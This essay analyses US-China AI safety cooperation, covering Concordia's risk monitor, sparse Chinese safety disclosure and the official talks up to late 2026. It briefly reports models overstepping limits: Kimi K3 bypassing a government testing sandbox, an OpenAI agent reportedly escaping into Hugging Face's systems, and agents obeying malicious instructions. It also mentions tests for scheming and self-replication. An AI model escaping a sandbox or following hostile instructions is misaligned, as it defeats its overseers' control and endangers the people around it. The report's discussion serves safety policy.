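In 2025, researchers used Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework to test models for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, scheming, self-replication and collusion between models. They judged each model by the framework's yellow and red lines. A developer may release a model as normal if it is below the yellow line, but should suspend work on it or withdraw it if it is past the red line. None of the models crossed a red line.

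This is serious work, but it comes from a research institute, and the leading companies have been slower. By autumn 2025 most Chinese developers had published no results from tests for CBRN misuse or loss of control. Disclosure seems to have remained rare a year later. A count by the research firm SemiAnalysis covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

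The companies may have run private tests, and many of the older or smaller models were probably too weak to be dangerous. But the count of 31 includes models with any published safety result, so at most 31 have published results on CBRN weapons or loss of control, and probably far fewer do.

There are some signs that Chinese AI companies are taking safety more seriously. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, that Z.AI had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and that Moonshot had limited its Kimi model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Moonshot had reason to be careful, because in August its Kimi K3 had bypassed a testing sandbox at the British government's AI Security Institute. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) thinks it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue.

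American companies do not set a high standard for comparison. No company scored above C- for "existential safety" in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached red lines, and some cited what their competitors might do. Tse objects to the same reasoning in the slogan about China.

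### Concordia's risk monitor

Because companies disclose so little, Concordia tests their models itself. Its risk monitor first covered models from 15 developers, both American and Chinese, in four fields: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. For each field, Concordia combines measures of a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards into a "risk index". The index can therefore rise when a model becomes more capable, even if its safeguards are as good as before.

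Concordia described the first results, from late 2025, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Over the previous year, the highest risk index of any model had risen by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These figures track only the riskiest model in each field, so the typical model may have changed much less.

The differences between developers in Concordia's own tests were awkward for Tse's case. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four fields, while the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes and then declines, including in cyber offence. The declines suggest, though, that Chinese developers can bring a high risk down within a few releases.

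In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This may be because developers can easily check whether a model refuses a dangerous question, but checking whether it would resist human control is much harder. If so, the filing system does little to correct the imbalance, because its pass marks are also based on answers and refusals.

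In its next update, in August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched the second version of the platform a few weeks earlier, and the change of version could account for part of the jump. The monitor also covers developers in both countries, so a general rise is stronger evidence of growing shared risk than of neglect by China in particular.

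## Objections from China hawks and the record of official talks

China hawks, who see China mainly as a strategic rival, often accept all the evidence about its safety work and still favour pressure over cooperation. Daniel Remler's report *Red Lines* (2026) sets out their case at length. Remler led AI policy in a State Department technology office before he joined the Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank that published the report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the official AI talks, shares part of this outlook. Both men are arguing against a position that many people hold, not against Tse personally.

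### Whether Beijing would keep its word

The host of The Cognitive Revolution told Tse that American officials repeatedly say nobody can trust the Chinese Communist Party. On this view, China may regulate chatbots sensibly at home but will still race in secret for a military advantage, and the US has to plan for that.

Tse gave The Cognitive Revolution three reasons for more trust. Chinese companies release most of their best models openly, so outsiders can examine them. Private firms, not the government, build those models. And most of the world's few hundred leading AI researchers know one another.

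The point about openness is a good one for models that are already public, since anyone can download Qwen or Kimi and test it more thoroughly than outsiders can test OpenAI's closed models. But the host pointed out that outsiders learn nothing from published weights about a model that a company has kept to itself. He saw the same problem on the American side, where OpenAI had announced a model that won a mathematics gold medal and did not plan to release it for some time. A lab that built a model capable of improving itself would have strong reasons not to publish it, so the other side may be unable to inspect the models it most needs to check.

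Private ownership is a much weaker reason to trust a Chinese company. Remler cites the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires every Chinese organisation and citizen to help the intelligence services. He concedes that "practical friction" slows the army's use of commercial AI, but he thinks no Chinese company could refuse a request from the Communist Party.

Friendships between researchers don't reveal secrets either, though they may help a little. A secret frontier project would probably need many of the same few hundred people, and if they stopped publishing, colleagues abroad might notice.

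How well the two countries can verify an agreement depends on what it covers. If they agreed not to release models that help people make pathogens, each could download the other's models and test them. An agreement not to train self-improving systems would require some way to see inside the other side's data centres, and nothing the two governments have announced provides for that. The hawks' objection about verification is strong against Tse's most ambitious red lines but fairly weak against rules on what companies may release.

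In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks talks can be useful without trust. He writes that the Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but a long discussion often shows whether the officials have thought hard about it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an American official thinks there is a 60% chance that China is serious about a particular risk. Serious counterparts would give detailed, competent answers 90% of the time, and unserious ones 30%. Competent answers should then raise the official's estimate to about 82% (0.54 out of 0.66), and poor answers should lower it to about 18% (0.06 out of 0.34). If a safety measure works only when both countries act, and is worth taking only when the estimate is above 75%, the official should support it only after hearing competent answers. But if Beijing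 could send equally impressive experts whether or not it was serious, the estimate should stay at 60%. Sheehan also accepts that understanding a risk does not guarantee action on it.

### Whether talks would slow the US or leak technology

President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). However, nothing the two countries have announced so far would slow an American lab, because none of it limits what a lab may build.

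The worry about leaks is more serious. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples of safety methods with other uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to earn better ratings. The same method can instil party ideology as easily as American values. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also help train it to carry them out. Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips.

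RAND's main precedent is the permissive action link, a device that controls who can use a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. It withheld the technology from Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. More reliable AI might likewise encourage China to use AI in military systems where it is still not reliable enough. Vice-Premier Ding's comparison with car brakes, which Tse quoted, has the same drawback.

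RAND concludes that it is safer to discuss how to manage risk and leave out the technology. The two sides could compare risk frameworks, definitions of red lines and procedures for reporting incidents. The US might learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form.

Tse's red lines and emergency plans fit this advice fairly well. His proposal to share test results is riskier, particularly if it includes sharing the tests themselves. Sheehan would accept more of that risk than RAND. He thinks ways of testing for dangerous abilities are among the most valuable things the two countries could exchange, and that Americans should probably want their adversaries to adopt a method that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. This standard is hard to apply because nobody can measure either percentage with much confidence.

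They disagree partly about how much a short lead is worth. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods eventually, but argues that even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials believe safety talks also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

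### Whether Chinese AI is itself the threat

Remler thinks the most significant risks come from the political system that builds and uses Chinese AI. He expects the party to use it for war, cyberattacks, censorship, surveillance and espionage, and to gain leverage over countries that come to depend on cheap Chinese models. He reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. In his view, Western researchers have focused on American labs and given Chinese developers a "free pass".

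Tse has no real answer to many of the hawks' objections. A Chinese military advantage in a war over Taiwan would endanger the US but not China, so the argument from shared risk doesn't apply to it. Safety talks would do little to reduce that danger, and Tse doesn't claim otherwise.

But Remler acknowledges that any capable system without adequate safeguards would pose some of the risks, and these are the ones Tse has in mind. A model that helps someone plan a biological attack is as dangerous to Shanghai as to Chicago. For risks like this, the weakness of Chinese safeguards is a reason to press Beijing for better ones. Chinese companies appear able to improve their safeguards quickly. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that an early version of DeepSeek's V3 model refused only about 11% of harmful biology questions in one of Concordia's tests, and that the next version was around the median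 for all the models tested.

The US could adopt all six of Remler's recommendations and still discuss red lines with China. For example, he wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and American diplomats to meet a core group of allies every month to share what they know about Chinese AI.

### Whether an American lead is enough

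Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that keeping American labs ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead does help against such attacks, because better models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The leading lab could also use its lead to do extra safety work without being overtaken, but it might not, and the lead alone does not stop the lab's own models from escaping control.

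Remler's argument is another reason to doubt that a lead provides safety. He argues that the US should measure what Chinese models can do rather than how far they trail American ones, because a focus on rankings "breeds complacency when the U.S. lead grows". A Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is a threat even if an American model could do it better.

A large lead could also provoke the country that is behind. This possibility is the basis of "mutual assured AI malfunction", the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to deter any bid for dominance by threatening sabotage.

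Tse gave the proposal some credit for recognising that dominance by one superpower is a bad goal. He objected that nobody could identify the trigger and that sabotage could lead to war, and both criticisms are hard to dismiss. He also said he hoped that the American race, as seen from Beijing, would not already count as a trigger. The host agreed and expected errors in both directions, since a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

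A defender could reply that the two countries can already sabotage each other's data centres, whether or not anyone calls this a strategy. That is probably true, but it supports setting up a crisis line more than it supports announcing a willingness to attack.

### Why Beijing distrusts Washington

Tse said American export controls on chips are perhaps one of the most significant obstacles to cooperation, at least from the Chinese point of view. He said the Chinese AI industry sees them as an attempt to hold China back, and resents them more because much of the computing power goes to civilian uses such as medical diagnosis. Chinese regulators have also been wary of chips that Washington allows, and in 2025 they raised concerns that Nvidia's H20 might contain back doors for tracking its location or shutting it down remotely.

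Some Chinese commentators see the talks as a sign of American weakness. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Times reported that they thought Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected more restrictions to follow. If Chinese officials agree, they may suspect that any limit the US proposes is another attempt to contain China.

According to a commentary from Tsinghua University, Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the US to shape much of it.

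They were right about further restrictions. The Commerce Department moved to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting still produced an understanding on military AI. So export controls do not prevent modest talks, although they may well rule out anything that requires Beijing to accept limits on its own development.

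American negotiators have kept AI safety separate from chip controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip controls were not part of the September talks. Sheehan agrees with keeping them separate. He would walk away if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety measures for chips, because he doubts that a government would do difficult safety work well as a half-hearted concession.

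### Talks between experts

Experts who do not speak for their governments can meet when officials will not. Diplomats call this Track 2 dialogue, or Track 1.5 when officials also attend. Tse's model is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries have discussed nuclear weapons since 1957. He thinks such meetings build trust and let experts work out policy ideas before governments consider them. He favours Singapore as a venue because it is neutral and many leading American and Chinese companies have offices there. His organisation, Concordia, runs such meetings and has an office in Singapore, so he has an interest in promoting both the meetings and the venue.

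RAND's nuclear history offers some support. RAND attributes the successful sharing of permissive action links with the Soviet Union partly to earlier contact between experts, and thinks a lack of such contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan. Contact on AI continues at several levels. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes an August 2026 meeting in Beijing of Chinese agencies and think tanks with American participants, including the Asia Society.

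It is hard to tell what these meetings have achieved. Scientists in Track 2 talks have agreed on statements about loss of control and biological risk, but there is little public evidence that the statements changed what either government did.

### What the governments have agreed

Official talks began with a decision by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. The main results since then are:

| Date and place | Result | Form |
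|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | One round of talks | No agreement |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written summaries of the leaders' meeting |
| May 2026, Beijing | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Announcement, with nothing signed |
| September 2026, Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Matching lines in each government's list of outcomes |
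| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's account on television |

The Geneva meeting went badly partly because the US sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the delegations differed because Beijing saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Brookings says the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but Fudan University describes it as a discussion of AI risks and global governance.

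Tse considers the November 2024 nuclear understanding a positive step that would have seemed surprising a few years earlier. He admits that it is "pretty high level" and that the two countries still have to work out how to apply it. He would like to extend the principle of human control to other critical decisions.

The two governments then held no official talks devoted to AI until September 2026 (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to restart the talks. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement on 19 May (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*), but the leaders signed nothing on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

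When the talks resumed, they took place within the two countries' trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement makes the bargain Sheehan warns against more tempting, because trade officials are used to exchanging concessions.

Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement at the Washington summit that followed, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs. But the summit did produce the clearest written commitment on AI since Trump returned to office. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's version. The White House version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses Trump's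 preferred term, "super intelligence". Both versions promise another exchange in or by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Neither text defines an incident. The Tsinghua commentary mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It isn't clear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such an event. By mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had warned that the leaders' support creates "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, set thresholds and follow up.

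Still, the channel is close to what Tse and RAND recommend. It requires little trust and reveals little technology. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be a step towards Tse's testing proposal, but so far it is only an expectation.

The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the nuclear one but is less firm. In a single interview, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.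 Trump and Xi could clarify it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
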